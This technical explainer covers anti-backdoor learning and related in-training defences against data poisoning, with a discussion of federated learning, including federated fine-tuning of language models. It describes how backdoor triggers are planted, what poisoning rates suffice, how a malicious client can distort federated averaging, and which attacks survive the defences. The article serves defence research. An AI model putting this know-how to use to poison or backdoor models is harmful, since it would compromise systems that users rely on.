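# Anti-backdoor learning, and why it is hard to use in federated learning

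## What is a backdoor, and how does federated learning train a model?

Anti-backdoor learning is a way to train a clean machine-learning model on data in which an attacker may have planted examples. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) introduced it for image classifiers. The method sets aside the examples that the model learns unusually fast, then makes the model unlearn them. It assumes that one party holds all the data and runs every step of training. In federated learning, by contrast, many devices or organisations train a shared model, each on its own data and machines, and a central server combines what they send back.

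### Loss and gradients

An image classifier takes a picture and gives each class a probability. Its output depends on its weights, often millions of adjustable numbers. Training compares the output with the picture's label and computes a loss, a number that is small when the two agree. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; if it is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3.

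The gradient is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the loss fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way, so the loss falls:

w ← w − η · ∇ℓ(w)

Here w stands for the weights, ℓ for the loss and η for the step size. Ordinary training repeats this step on small batches of examples, and one pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. Gradient ascent changes the minus sign to a plus, to raise the loss on chosen examples and make the model worse at them. Each example has its own loss, so whoever runs the training can check at any time how well the model has learned it.

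### A small patch on a picture

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that makes a model give an attacker's chosen output whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on other inputs. For example, an attacker might target a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. The attacker picks "bird" as the target class, stamps a black-and-white pattern of 3×3 pixels into the corner of a few hundred pictures of trucks, cats and ships, relabels them all as birds, and slips these poisoned examples into the training data. A model trained on this data learns what trucks and cats look like, but also learns that the corner pattern means "bird". The attacker can then make the model classify nearly any picture as a bird by adding the pattern.

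In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) put a backdoor in a detector of US traffic signs. They trained it on data in which some stop signs carried a sticker about the size of a Post-it note and were labelled as speed limits. When the sticker was a yellow square, the detector classified about 90% of the stickered stop signs as speed limits. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary pictures would have had little reason to reject it. They also stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

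A backdoor attack can succeed with very little poisoned data. When Li and colleagues ran six attacks on CIFAR-10, four of them worked almost every time at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, or 250 of the 50,000 pictures.

Two measures describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of test inputs with the trigger that the model classifies as the target class, so a defender wants it low. Neither measure is enough alone. For example, a model that classifies every input as "cat" has an attack success rate of zero for the target class "bird", but it misclassifies every input that isn't a cat.

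Papers define the attack success rate slightly differently, which can cause small differences between their results. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) counts only test pictures that do not already belong to the target class. The formula in the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does not exclude them. With ten classes of equal size, a perfect model without a backdoor would score 0% under the first definition and 10% under the second, because it correctly labels the pictures that really belong to the target class.

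### Dirty and clean labels

The bird attack above is a dirty-label attack: the attacker adds the trigger and also changes the label. Its weak point is that a truck labelled "bird" looks wrong to anyone who checks. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trustworthy pictures and used it to score a training set in which 100 of 50,000 pictures were poisoned. Among the 300 or so pictures with the highest loss they found about 20 of the poisoned ones, all plainly mislabelled. (The loss is high here because the scoring model never trained on the poison. In a model that does train on it, the loss on poisoned examples drops unusually fast, and anti-backdoor learning relies on that.)

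In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only pictures that really belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone. Simply stamping the trigger pattern on these pictures barely works. When Turner and colleagues tried this with different target classes, only one class passed 50% attack success, even at 25% poisoning. The model can already recognise a bird by its shape, so it relies little on the pattern in the corner. They therefore made the pictures harder to recognise before stamping them, either with small adversarial perturbations (pixel changes computed to mislead a classifier) or by using a generative model to shift each picture slightly towards another class. A person still sees a bird, but the trigger is now easier for the model to learn than the bird's shape.

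Clean-label attacks are stealthier, but according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), they generally need a higher poisoning rate and still reach a lower attack success rate. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the vast majority test only against dirty-label attacks, although clean-label ones are the more realistic threat. A good score against the corner patch is therefore weaker evidence of a defence's effectiveness than it appears.

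### Where a defence can act

Abad and colleagues sort defences by what the defender controls. A pre-training defence cleans the dataset before training. A post-training defence looks for a backdoor in a finished model or tries to remove one. An in-training defence changes the training process so that the model does not learn the backdoor or does not keep it. For this, the defender needs the training data, the model, its weights and settings, and control of the whole procedure. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, adds an inference stage, where the defender tries to stop the trigger from working in a model already in use.

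Of the defences that Abad and colleagues counted, nearly 60% are post-training methods and 33% are in-training methods, the group that includes anti-backdoor learning. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) use "anti-backdoor learning" for all in-training defences, but in its narrower sense the term refers only to the 2021 method. They argue that only in-training defences tackle data poisoning at its roots. The argument has some merit, because a post-training defender has to repair a model after the attack has succeeded. However, in-training defences require the defender to have a lot of control over training.

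### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, coined the term "federated learning" for a system in which phones improve a shared model without uploading their photos or messages. The participants are the clients. Their algorithm, federated averaging, is still the usual starting point, and Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a round of such training into five steps:

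1. The server picks some of the available clients.
2. Those clients download the current model and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data. This is local training.
4. The server collects the clients' updates, meaning the changes in their weights, or an aggregate of them. Under secure aggregation it learns only the sum.
5. The server changes the shared model accordingly, and the next round begins.

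The combination is a weighted average. If K clients take part, client k has nₖ examples and ends its local training with weights wₖ, and n is the total number of examples, the new shared model is

w_new = (n₁/n) · w₁ + (n₂/n) · w₂ + … + (n_K/n) · w_K

Suppose that a model has a single weight, which stands at 1.00 when the round begins, and that three clients take part.

| Client | Examples | Share of all examples | Weight after local training | Share × weight |
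|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| New shared model | 1,000 | 1.0 | | 1.34 |

Averaging the updates gives the same result. A sends +1.00, B sends −0.20 and C sends +0.50, and the sum of these updates, weighted by their shares, is +0.34. In a real model, the server does this for every weight at once.

Weighting by the number of examples makes each example count equally, regardless of which client holds it. If every client took exactly one gradient step on all its data, the weighted average of their models would match the result of one step of ordinary training on the pooled data. In federated averaging, clients usually take many steps per round to reduce communication, so this equivalence no longer holds. With batches of 10 examples and five passes over its data, client C takes 300 steps before sending its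 model back. In their experiments, McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds with this approach than with one step per round.

Averaging separately trained models sometimes produces a bad model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit recognisers on different small samples. The average of the two performed badly when they had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either model alone. In federated averaging, all clients start each round from the same model, which makes averaging more likely to work.

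Differences between clients' data, called heterogeneity, remain a problem. One person photographs dogs, another photographs receipts, and some use the app far more than others. The loss on one client's examples can therefore be a very poor estimate of the loss over everyone's.

### Many devices or a few organisations

Avent and colleagues distinguish two kinds of federation. Cross-device federations consist of phones or other devices, potentially up to ten billion. A typical round uses between 50 and 5,000 devices, of which 5% or more may drop out before they finish, and each device will probably take part only once in training a model. Google's Gboard keyboard was an early example. Cross-silo federations join a few organisations, typically 2 to 100, such as hospitals or banks that cannot pool their records. Their members are nearly always online, the server can identify each one, and they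 can take part in every round.

Cross-silo federated learning is now used to fine-tune language models. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes organisations that train a shared model to follow instructions without showing one another their question-and-answer data. Sending a whole language model back and forth would use a lot of bandwidth, so the clients usually freeze its original weights and train only small added matrices, a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). They send these matrices to the server, which combines them with the same weighted average.

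### Three attackers

Anti-backdoor learning was designed against an attacker who can only contribute poisoned pictures or text to a central dataset that someone else will train on. *SCR* (2026), a method for detecting poisoned examples, still assumes that the attacker can change the images he contributes and their labels but has no control over training, while the defender has full access to the data and chooses how to train. Li and colleagues focused on a single dataset and a single model, and wrote that backdoor attacks on federated learning need different defences.

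A malicious data supplier can attack a federation in much the same way without controlling any client. The supplier writes poisoned reviews, conversations or code, which honest organisations collect with their other data. Zhao and colleagues point out that the shared model can then acquire a backdoor even though every client follows the rules. In their experiments with poison spread evenly over all clients, the backdoor began to appear when about 2% of each client's examples were poisoned, and was pronounced at around 10%. However, each client holds its poisoned examples on its own machines and would want to remove them.

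A malicious client removes that last advantage, because the attacker controls a participant and can change its data, its training code and the update it sends, or skip training altogether. In the three-client example, suppose the attacker controls A, wants the shared weight to be 3.00, and correctly guesses what B and C will send. If A reports 18.60 instead of 2.00, the average is 3.00, even though A holds only a tenth of the data. Nothing in the averaging formula prevents this. How much damage one such client can do depends on the federation. Among millions of phones, it may get only one chance to attack, and Avent and colleagues think such a client may be insignificant there. In a federation of ten banks, it can attack in every round and adjust as it goes.

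Malicious data suppliers are worth defending against as well as malicious clients, even though a malicious client can do everything a supplier can and more. Avent and colleagues argue that a defence that really stopped clients from sending poisoned updates would stop poisoned data too, but existing defences fall short of that. Zhao and colleagues observe that most of them work only when fewer than half of the clients have poisoned data. A supplier whose text ends up in every client's collection breaks that condition without controlling any client.

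## How does anti-backdoor learning suppress a backdoor during training?

Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) lets the model learn the backdoor first and removes it only near the end of training. Li and colleagues based the method on the observations that a model learns poisoned examples faster than clean ones and that the poisoned examples all have the same target label.

### Poisoned examples are easy to learn

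To measure the difference in speed, Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks, one at a time, and trained a small image classifier on each version in the ordinary way. The average loss dropped much faster on the poisoned pictures than on the clean ones in all nine cases. For six of the attacks, the loss on the poisoned pictures was almost zero after two epochs, while the loss on the clean pictures was still declining gradually. The loss on the poisoned pictures dropped faster for stronger attacks, and faster at a poisoning rate of 10% than at 1%.

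The likely reason is that the trigger is a shortcut. A model needs many epochs to learn what birds look like from different angles and against different backgrounds, but a patch in the corner predicts the label "bird" every time. Li and colleagues argue that attackers can't easily avoid this, because if a trigger were hard to learn, the attack would fail or need far more poisoned examples. But two of the nine attacks, which work on the network's internal features, did slow the drop in loss somewhat.

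Li and colleagues found that a defender can't reliably prevent a backdoor by training for a few epochs and then deleting the pictures with the lowest loss. Poisoned pictures have a low loss on average, but some still have a high loss and would escape the filter, and some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned pictures. Waiting longer doesn't help, because after about 20 epochs many clean pictures have a low loss too. By the time the defender can recognise the poisoned pictures, the model has already learned the backdoor from them, and deleting them doesn't remove it from that model.

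### All poisoned examples point to one class

In the bird attack, every poisoned picture has the label "bird", so the defender has only one association to break, between the corner patch and that label. The model learns much the same thing from 500 of these pictures as from 5,000, so a few can represent the rest.

ABL may work even when an attack has more than one target class. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, tested it on CIFAR-10 against an attack whose trigger moves each picture to the next class in the list, so all ten classes are targets. ABL still cut the attack success rate from 89.6% to 2.7%.

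### The clean task and the backdoor task

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the whole dataset. If 10% of the data is poisoned, this average has two parts:

average loss = 0.9 · (average loss on clean examples) + 0.1 · (average loss on poisoned examples)

Li and colleagues call the first part the clean task and the second part the backdoor task. (Their formula leaves out the weights 0.9 and 0.1, a detail that matters later.) Ordinary training lowers both parts, so the model becomes good at both tasks. The defender would rather lower the loss on the clean examples and raise it on the poisoned ones:

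L = E_clean[ℓ] − E_poisoned[ℓ]

Here E is the average over a set. The defender can't compute this objective without knowing which examples are poisoned, so ABL begins with a stage that estimates the two sets.

### Isolation: a loss with a threshold

In the isolation stage, the defender trains on all the data but replaces the ordinary loss with this one:

L_isolation = E_all[ sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ ]

The threshold γ is 0.5 in the main experiments. The sign function gives +1 if an example's loss is above the threshold and −1 if it is below. The table shows what happens to an example with a loss of 0.1, which the model has already learned well, and to one with a loss of 1.2.

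| | Loss 0.1 | Loss 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the labelled class | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Loss minus threshold | −0.4 | +0.7 |
| Sign | −1 | +1 |
| Contribution to L_isolation | −0.1 | +1.2 |
| Effect of a training step | Loss rises | Loss falls |

Training always tries to make the total smaller. For the example with a loss of 1.2, that means bringing the loss down, as in ordinary training. For the other example, the contribution is −0.1, and the way to make it smaller is to move it to, say, −0.2, which means raising the loss from 0.1 to 0.2. In terms of the update rule, the step becomes

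w ← w − η · sign(ℓ − γ) · ∇ℓ(w)

so it is gradient descent above the threshold and gradient ascent below it. Li and colleagues call this local gradient ascent, because it only pushes the loss back towards a fixed value.

A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.61 for the labelled class, so the threshold lets the model become fairly confident about a clean picture but not very confident. The loss on clean pictures therefore stops converging towards zero. The same rule applies to the poisoned pictures, but their loss still ends up lower. Li and colleagues attribute this to the loss on poisoned pictures falling so fast that they escape the constraint. A plausible mechanism is that the poisoned pictures share a trigger, so a step that lowers the loss on one of them lowers it on the others too. Experiments support this separation between clean and poisoned pictures, but the paper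 doesn't prove that it must occur.

At the end of this stage, the defender ranks all examples by loss and sets aside those with the lowest values. The share set aside, called the isolation rate, is 1% in the main experiments. The remaining 99% is presumed clean.

The exact form of the loss isn't essential. Flooding, which other researchers proposed against overfitting, uses |ℓ − b| + b, where b is a chosen level. For a single example with b = γ, it has the same gradient as the isolation loss. When Li and colleagues substituted flooding, the defence worked about as well against four attacks, though slightly worse against two. BackdoorBench's implementation of the method, *defense.abl*, offers both options.

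### Unlearning: descent on one set, ascent on the other

For the later part of training, ABL uses the objective that the defender wanted in the first place, with the estimated sets in place of the true ones:

L_unlearning = E_presumed clean[ℓ] − E_isolated[ℓ]

Minimising this loss applies gradient descent to the presumed clean set and gradient ascent to the isolated set. An isolated picture might show a truck with the corner patch and the label "bird". Gradient ascent raises the loss on this picture, which lowers the probability the model gives to "bird". Since the model relied mainly on the patch for that answer, the update weakens the link between the patch and the class. The descent term preserves the model's ability to recognise trucks, cats and real birds.

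Li and colleagues call this step global gradient ascent, because no threshold limits how far the loss may rise.

### A CIFAR-10 run in numbers

At a poisoning rate of 10%, 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures carry the trigger. ABL isolates 1% of the dataset, or 500 pictures. If all 500 are poisoned, the other 4,500 poisoned pictures still make up about 9% of the 49,500 in the presumed clean set.

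The main text of the paper describes two stages over 100 epochs, with the switch at epoch 20. The appendix adds a middle phase of 60 ordinary epochs:

| Epochs | Training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | Isolation loss on all 50,000 pictures, then isolation of the 500 with the lowest loss | Find a sample of the poison |
| 21–80 | Ordinary training with data augmentation | Recover clean accuracy |
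| 81–100 | Unlearning loss, with a learning rate 1,000 times lower than at the start | Remove the backdoor |

Clean accuracy has to be recovered because the threshold has limited how much the model learns from clean pictures for 20 epochs. The middle phase also trains the model for another 60 epochs on the remaining poisoned pictures. In the log that Li and colleagues published with their code, the attack success rate is 100% in every logged epoch of this phase. ABL is an in-training defence in the sense that it removes the backdoor as part of the training procedure, but the model has a working backdoor for most of the run, and anyone who stopped at epoch 80 would get a compromised model.

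The last phase of the logged run, unlearning, was very short. The first epoch cut the attack success rate from 100% to 15.84%, and the second cut it to 0.30%. After four epochs, the rate was 0.16%, and clean accuracy had fallen from 93.24% to 91.80%. The run's settings differed slightly from the paper's, including a learning rate of 0.0005 instead of the 0.0001 given in the appendix. The paper reports clean accuracy of 86.11% for the same attack. In their conference talk, Li and colleagues recommended 10 to 20 epochs of unlearning.

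Li and colleagues report that the extra computation for isolation takes about 230 seconds on CIFAR-10, less than 10% of the time for ordinary training.

### Why 500 pictures can outweigh 4,500

During unlearning, 500 poisoned pictures weaken the model's response to the trigger, while 4,500 others strengthen it. The 500 can have the larger effect because the formula averages each set separately, which gives each picture in the smaller set more weight.

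In the presumed clean set, each picture has a weight of 1/49,500. The 4,500 poisoned pictures there have a combined weight of

4,500 / 49,500 ≈ 0.09

In the isolated set, each picture has a weight of 1/500, and the whole set has a weight of

500 / 500 = 1

The formula averages the isolated pictures separately from the rest, so each isolated picture counts 99 times as much as a picture in the other set. If every poisoned picture would otherwise affect the link between the trigger and the target class equally, the effect that weakens the link is 11 times as strong as the effect that strengthens it. In a single average over all 50,000 pictures, the 4,500 poisoned pictures in the other set would outweigh the 500 isolated ones by nine to one, and training would strengthen the link.

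Li and colleagues do not give this calculation, but it follows from their formula. Their published code appears to favor unlearning even more, because it seems to omit the descent term and train only on the 500 isolated pictures in this phase. Those pictures make about eight batches of 64, which would explain why the unlearning part of the log lacks the progress lines that the middle phase prints after every 200 batches. The loss on clean test pictures also rises from 0.29 to 0.37, as it might without a descent term. Gao and colleagues similarly describe their own run of ABL as five epochs of unlearning on the isolated samples. BackdoorBench, however, lists both halves of the formula for this step, so that the model unlearns the isolated data and learns the rest.

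If the code uses only the isolated pictures, the 4,500 others don't affect training in the last phase. The model then keeps its clean accuracy mainly because the phase has only 32 small steps (four epochs of eight batches).

The log also differs from the appendix on the middle phase, which uses the full training set according to the appendix. The log shows 774 batches per epoch, and the accuracy on single batches moves in steps of 1/64, so a batch seems to hold 64 pictures. That makes about 49,500 pictures per epoch, while the full 50,000 would need 782 batches. The code apparently leaves out the 500 isolated pictures. This hardly affects the outcome, since 4,500 poisoned pictures are more than enough to maintain the backdoor, but it could matter to anyone trying to reproduce the method exactly.

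### Does the threshold find the right pictures?

Li and colleagues tested isolation on its own by counting how many of the isolated pictures were poisoned. They used the small-patch attack from *BadNets* at a poisoning rate of 10% and isolated 1% of the data after 20 epochs. With γ = 0, which amounts to ordinary training, only 26% of the isolated CIFAR-10 pictures were poisoned. That is about 130 out of 500, compared with 50 in a random draw, and the model would also unlearn the other 370 or so, which are clean. With γ = 0.5, all 500 were poisoned. The same change raised the poisoned share from 21% to 100% on a 12-class subset of ImageNet, and from 89% to 100% on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs.

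Thresholds of 1.0 and 1.5 also gave 100% on all three datasets, although the higher value made training less stable. Li and colleagues conclude that the method isn't sensitive to the threshold, but this test covered only one attack, which is among the easiest to detect. Gao and colleagues found ABL sensitive to γ and searched six values between 0 and 0.5 for the best result against each attack. A real defender can't choose γ this way, because measuring the attack success rate requires knowing the trigger.

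The isolation stage also did better than two older detection methods, which look for unusual patterns in the network's internal activity. Both older methods found the poisoned pictures in the two attacks with a compact trigger, but did poorly against four attacks with more complex triggers, most of which cover the whole picture. ABL had the highest precision against all six. Its task is easier than cleaning the whole dataset, because it needs to correctly pick only 500 of the 5,000 poisoned pictures.

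### Is gradient ascent really needed?

A defender who has isolated a set of suspect pictures could discard them and train a new model on the rest. Li and colleagues compared ABL with this method and nine other alternatives, at isolation rates of 20% and 1%. The 20% set includes most of the poisoned pictures but also many clean ones. The table gives the attack success rate for some of the methods. The rate was 100% before unlearning.

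| Method | 20% isolated | 1% isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the isolated pictures and retrain from scratch | 11.21% | 100% |
| Relabel them with a model trained on the rest | 21.26% | 100% |
| Shuffle their labels | 30.23% | 99.98% |
| Add noise to their pixels | 57.54% | 100% |
| Discard them and fine-tune all layers | 99.12% | 100% |
| ABL | 3.04% | 3.04% |

(ABL's clean accuracy is also identical in the two comparisons, so its result in the 20% column probably comes from the run with 1%.)

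At an isolation rate of 1%, every alternative to gradient ascent fails. Retraining without the 500 isolated pictures leaves 4,500 poisoned ones in the data, and the new model learns the backdoor again. The defender would have to find and delete more than 4,950 of the 5,000 poisoned pictures, or 99%, to stop an attack that needs only 50, while gradient ascent needs only a representative sample. This is the strongest evidence that ABL's results come from the unlearning step and not just from removing suspicious data.

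In the ablation by Li and colleagues, shuffling 1% of the labels had practically no effect, because the model kept learning the original association from the other 4,500 poisoned pictures. This also qualifies their suggestion that a backdoor's single target class makes it easy to break by shuffling the labels of a few low-loss examples.

Li and colleagues tried isolation rates from 1% to 20% against six attacks. Isolating more pictures lowered the attack success rate, but it also lowered clean accuracy because the model unlearned more clean pictures. Rates below 5% worked reasonably well. The timing of the switch mattered less. The small-patch attack's success rate stayed between 1.12% and 4.05% with the switch at epoch 10, 20, 30 or 40.

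The unlearning step can also work without the isolation step, as a post-training defence that doesn't depend on tracking how fast the model learns each example. In another experiment, Li and colleagues started with 500 clean pictures and a trained model that had a backdoor. They used Neural Cleanse, an existing method, to reconstruct a likely trigger from the model, then applied gradient ascent to pictures with that trigger. The attack success rate fell from 100% to between 0.12% and 5.33% for four attacks.

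### Where might the trigger's effect go?

*Don't Shift the Trigger* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that gradient ascent can create a new backdoor in text classifiers. Lowering the probability of the target class necessarily raises the probability of others. Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, so the loss on poisoned examples can grow without limit, and one of the other classes tends to gain most of the freed probability. The trigger then sends inputs to that class instead of the original target. If there are only two classes, the trigger can only shift to the other one. Zhao, Xie and colleagues call this effect trigger shifting, and counter it with a penalty that weakens the ascent as unlearning proceeds.

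Such a shift doesn't show up in the attack success rate. Suppose that after unlearning, the corner patch makes the model classify trucks as ships instead of birds. The attack success rate for "bird" is then zero and clean accuracy is unaffected, yet the patch still controls the model's output. Li and colleagues report only these two measures, so their results don't rule this out for ABL. In their code's log, the average loss on pictures with the trigger climbed from about zero to 19.3 in four epochs and was still rising. A good model would also have a high loss on these pictures, because it should be confident that a truck with a patch isn't a bird. Settling the question would require checking how often the model gives pictures with the trigger their original, correct label.

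*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) raises a more general doubt. It finds that methods based on unconstrained gradient ascent often fail to make a model forget chosen data, and attributes this to statistical dependence between the data to forget and the data to keep. This dependence is extreme in ABL, because the 4,500 pictures it keeps have the same trigger and label as the 500 it tries to unlearn. But ABL has a narrower goal than unlearning in general. It needs the trigger to stop working, but the model doesn't have to behave as if it had never seen the 500 pictures. The drop from 100% to 3.04% shows that ABL can achieve this at least for a simple patch.

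### Results against ten attacks

In their main test, Li and colleagues ran ten attacks on CIFAR-10, each at a poisoning rate of 10%, and used the same ABL settings throughout. The average attack success rate was 97.73% without a defence and 7.69% with ABL.

| Attack | Trigger | Attack success rate with ABL |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small grid pattern in a fixed place | 3.04% |
| Trojan | Watermark computed from a trained network | 3.81% |
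| Blend | Pattern mixed into the whole picture | 16.23% |
| Dynamic | A different pattern for each picture | 18.46% |
| SIG | Wave-like stripes, with clean labels | 0.09% |
| CL | Grid pattern plus adversarial noise, with clean labels | 0% |
| FC | Changes computed to imitate another picture's internal features | 0.08% |
| DFST | A change in the picture's style | 5.33% |
| LBA | Pattern optimised to act on internal features | 0.06% |
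| CBA | A mixture of features from ordinary objects | 29.81% |

The remaining success rate varies widely between attacks. Blend, Dynamic and CBA account for more than four fifths of the remaining attack success, while the other seven attacks succeed less than 2% of the time on average. The highest rate, 29.81%, is more relevant than the average if an attacker can choose which attack to use, because nearly one in three attempts still works.

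Li and colleagues suspect that Blend is hard to counter because its pattern blends into the background and could pass for part of a clean picture. They give the same explanation for SIG, but the data support it less well, since ABL cut SIG's attack success rate to 0.09% on CIFAR-10 and 0.18% on the ImageNet subset. ABL was also weak against Blend on the other datasets, where the attack still succeeded 24.59% of the time on GTSRB and 21.42% on the ImageNet subset. The average success rate was 7.27% over five attacks on GTSRB and 6.00% over four on the ImageNet subset. Li and colleagues left some attacks out of these two sets of tests because they couldn't reproduce them.

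They also compared ABL with three post-training defences. The best of these, neural attention distillation, retrains the model on a small set of trusted clean pictures, 5% of the data in these experiments. It left an average attack success rate of 20.40% on CIFAR-10. ABL achieved a lower average without any trusted data, although neural attention distillation did better against the Blend attack, with a rate of 4.56%. The comparison isn't quite even, since ABL requires full control over training, while the other methods can be applied to a finished model.

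ABL appears to reduce accuracy only slightly. When the training data contained no poison, it lowered clean accuracy from 89.12% to 88.41% on CIFAR-10, and by about 1.5 percentage points on each of the other two datasets. Some loss is expected because ABL always isolates 1% of the data and makes the model unlearn it. On a clean dataset, this means unlearning good examples.

On poisoned CIFAR-10 data, average clean accuracy was slightly higher with ABL (84.76%) than without a defence (83.55%). That gain may come partly from data augmentation, which means randomly cropping, flipping and masking pictures during training. Li and colleagues used augmentation in ABL's middle phase but left it out when training the undefended models, because it weakens backdoors. All the figures are averages over several runs, but the paper gives no error bars, so differences this small don't mean much.

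### Less poison and more poison

At a poisoning rate of 1%, CIFAR-10 contains 500 poisoned pictures, as many as ABL isolates. ABL did slightly better at this rate than at 10%, with the success rate of the Blend attack falling to 8.58% and that of Dynamic to 13.36%. At lower rates, the isolated set would have to include clean pictures. With 250 poisoned pictures, which is enough for several attacks to succeed, at least half of the 500 isolated pictures would be clean.

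Li and colleagues also raised the poisoning rate to 50% and 70% while keeping the isolation rate at 1%. Without a defence, all four attacks in this test succeeded every time. The table gives the attack success rate with ABL.

| Attack | 10% poisoned | 50% poisoned | 70% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.04% | 4.98% | 5.02% |
| Trojan | 3.81% | 16.11% | 29.29% |
| Blend | 16.23% | 27.28% | 62.28% |
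| Dynamic | 18.46% | 25.74% | 69.36% |

The small-patch attack remains almost harmless even when 70% of the pictures (35,000 of 50,000) are poisoned, but ABL breaks down against Blend and Dynamic at that rate. In the unlearning formula, the pull towards forgetting also loses much of its advantage as the poisoning rate rises. At 10%, the poisoned pictures in the presumed clean set have a combined weight of 0.09, compared with 1 for the isolated set. Their weight rises to 0.49 at 50% and 0.70 at 70%. The pull towards forgetting is still stronger at 70%, so these weights alone would not predict a breakdown.

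Clean accuracy also falls more in these conditions. At 50% poisoning, ABL lowered it by about two to five percentage points, in addition to the loss caused by the poison itself. Li and colleagues reply that nobody should train on a dataset that is 70% poisoned, which is reasonable for a company that can inspect its data.

None of the ten attacks in these experiments was designed to evade ABL. Li and colleagues acknowledged that an adaptive attack might keep the loss on poisoned examples above the threshold, but they knew of no way to do so without manipulating the training procedure.

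## How do later in-training defences differ, and how well do they hold up?

ABL needs to find only some of the poisoned examples, but its unlearning step can lower clean accuracy, and some attacks survive it. Most later methods instead sort the whole dataset into a clean part and a suspect part, then train the final model without using the suspect examples' labels. Gao and colleagues point out that ABL selects its suspect examples once and never revises the selection, so mistakes are hard to undo.

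Sorting all the training pictures into poisoned and clean has to be far more accurate than picking out a sample of poisoned ones, since a few dozen missed pictures can be enough for an attack. The later methods differ mainly in how they recognise the last few hundred poisoned pictures.

### DBD: features before labels

DBD (decoupling-based backdoor defence, 2022) first trains most layers of an image classifier by self-supervised learning, which uses the pictures but not their labels. These layers turn a picture into a list of features, and the last layer turns the features into class probabilities. After 1,000 epochs of this training, a truck with the corner patch should get roughly the features of a truck, because nothing has yet connected the patch with "bird".

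DBD then trains only the last layer, using the labels, for 10 epochs. The label "bird" doesn't match a picture with truck features, so the loss on poisoned pictures stays high, whereas ABL identifies poisoned pictures by their low loss. DBD treats the half of the dataset with the lowest loss as clean, then applies semi-supervised learning, which uses the pictures and labels from that half but only the pictures from the other.

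Training the last layer exposes it to every poisoned label. Gao and colleagues blame this step for DBD's failure against IAB, an attack that generates a different trigger for each picture. On CIFAR-10, IAB succeeded 100% of the time against DBD. DBD is also slow, taking about 14 times as long as ABL in their timings.

### D-ST and CBD: altered pictures and a decoy model

D-ST (2022) relies on poisoned pictures being more sensitive than clean ones to image transformations, such as rotating or cropping. This is plausibly because a patched truck loses its only link to "bird" when the patch moves or disappears, while a clean truck still looks like a truck when rotated. D-ST always marks 20% of the dataset as clean and 5% as poisoned, whatever the real amount of poison, and leaves the rest as uncertain. It learns features from all three groups before it trains a classifier.

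CBD (2023) trains a first model on all the data, without sorting it, for only a few epochs, so that the model learns the backdoor and little else. It then trains a second model and pushes it to be statistically independent of the first. Because the first model relies on the trigger, the second should avoid it. The length of the first phase matters, because if the first model has also learned to recognise trucks and cats, the second is steered away from that knowledge too.

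### ASD: two pools that change during training

Unlike the other defences described here, Gao and colleagues' ASD (adaptively splitting dataset-based defence) normally needs trusted data, though only ten clean pictures per class. On CIFAR-10, these 100 pictures form the initial clean pool. All the training data goes into the polluted pool, whose labels the model doesn't use.

As training proceeds, ASD moves the pictures with the lowest loss into the clean pool. For the first 60 epochs, it takes a quota from each class to keep the small pool balanced. After that, it takes the pictures with the lowest loss in the whole dataset, because a growing quota for birds would eventually include patched trucks labelled "bird".

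By epoch 90, the clean pictures still outside the clean pool are unusual or ambiguous ones, with loss as high as that of the poisoned pictures. To tell them apart, ASD copies the model and trains the copy for one epoch on the whole dataset with all the labels. The loss on poisoned pictures drops sharply because the trigger is easy to learn, while the loss on difficult clean pictures hardly changes. ASD adds the pictures with the smallest drop to the clean pool and discards the copy. Without this last stage, clean accuracy reached only about 80%.

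Gao and colleagues' main test used six attacks on CIFAR-10, mostly with 5% poisoning. The average attack success rate was 1.1% with ASD and 2.1% with ABL, and clean accuracy was 93.3% with ASD and 88.7% with ABL. ASD still worked when three of its trusted pictures were poisoned, but with four, the Blend attack succeeded 99.9% of the time and a clean-label attack 98.9%. A defender without trusted CIFAR-10 pictures could start from 100 clean ImageNet pictures instead, which kept the success rate of the four attacks tested at 3.5% or below.

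### HARVEY: a model that knows the backdoor

HARVEY (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) trains a reference model to learn the backdoor and as little else as possible, then removes the pictures that this model recognises. The reference model targets the backdoor because a trigger is much easier to recognise than clean pictures, some of which will always be difficult for a model.

To score the pictures, HARVEY uses reverse cross-entropy. This loss swaps the roles that the model's probabilities and the label play in ordinary cross-entropy. A label amounts to a probability of 1 for one class and 0 for the others, and since the logarithm of 0 is undefined, a tiny number ε takes its place. The formula then reduces to

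reverse cross-entropy = C · (1 − p), where p is the probability of the labelled class and C = −log ε

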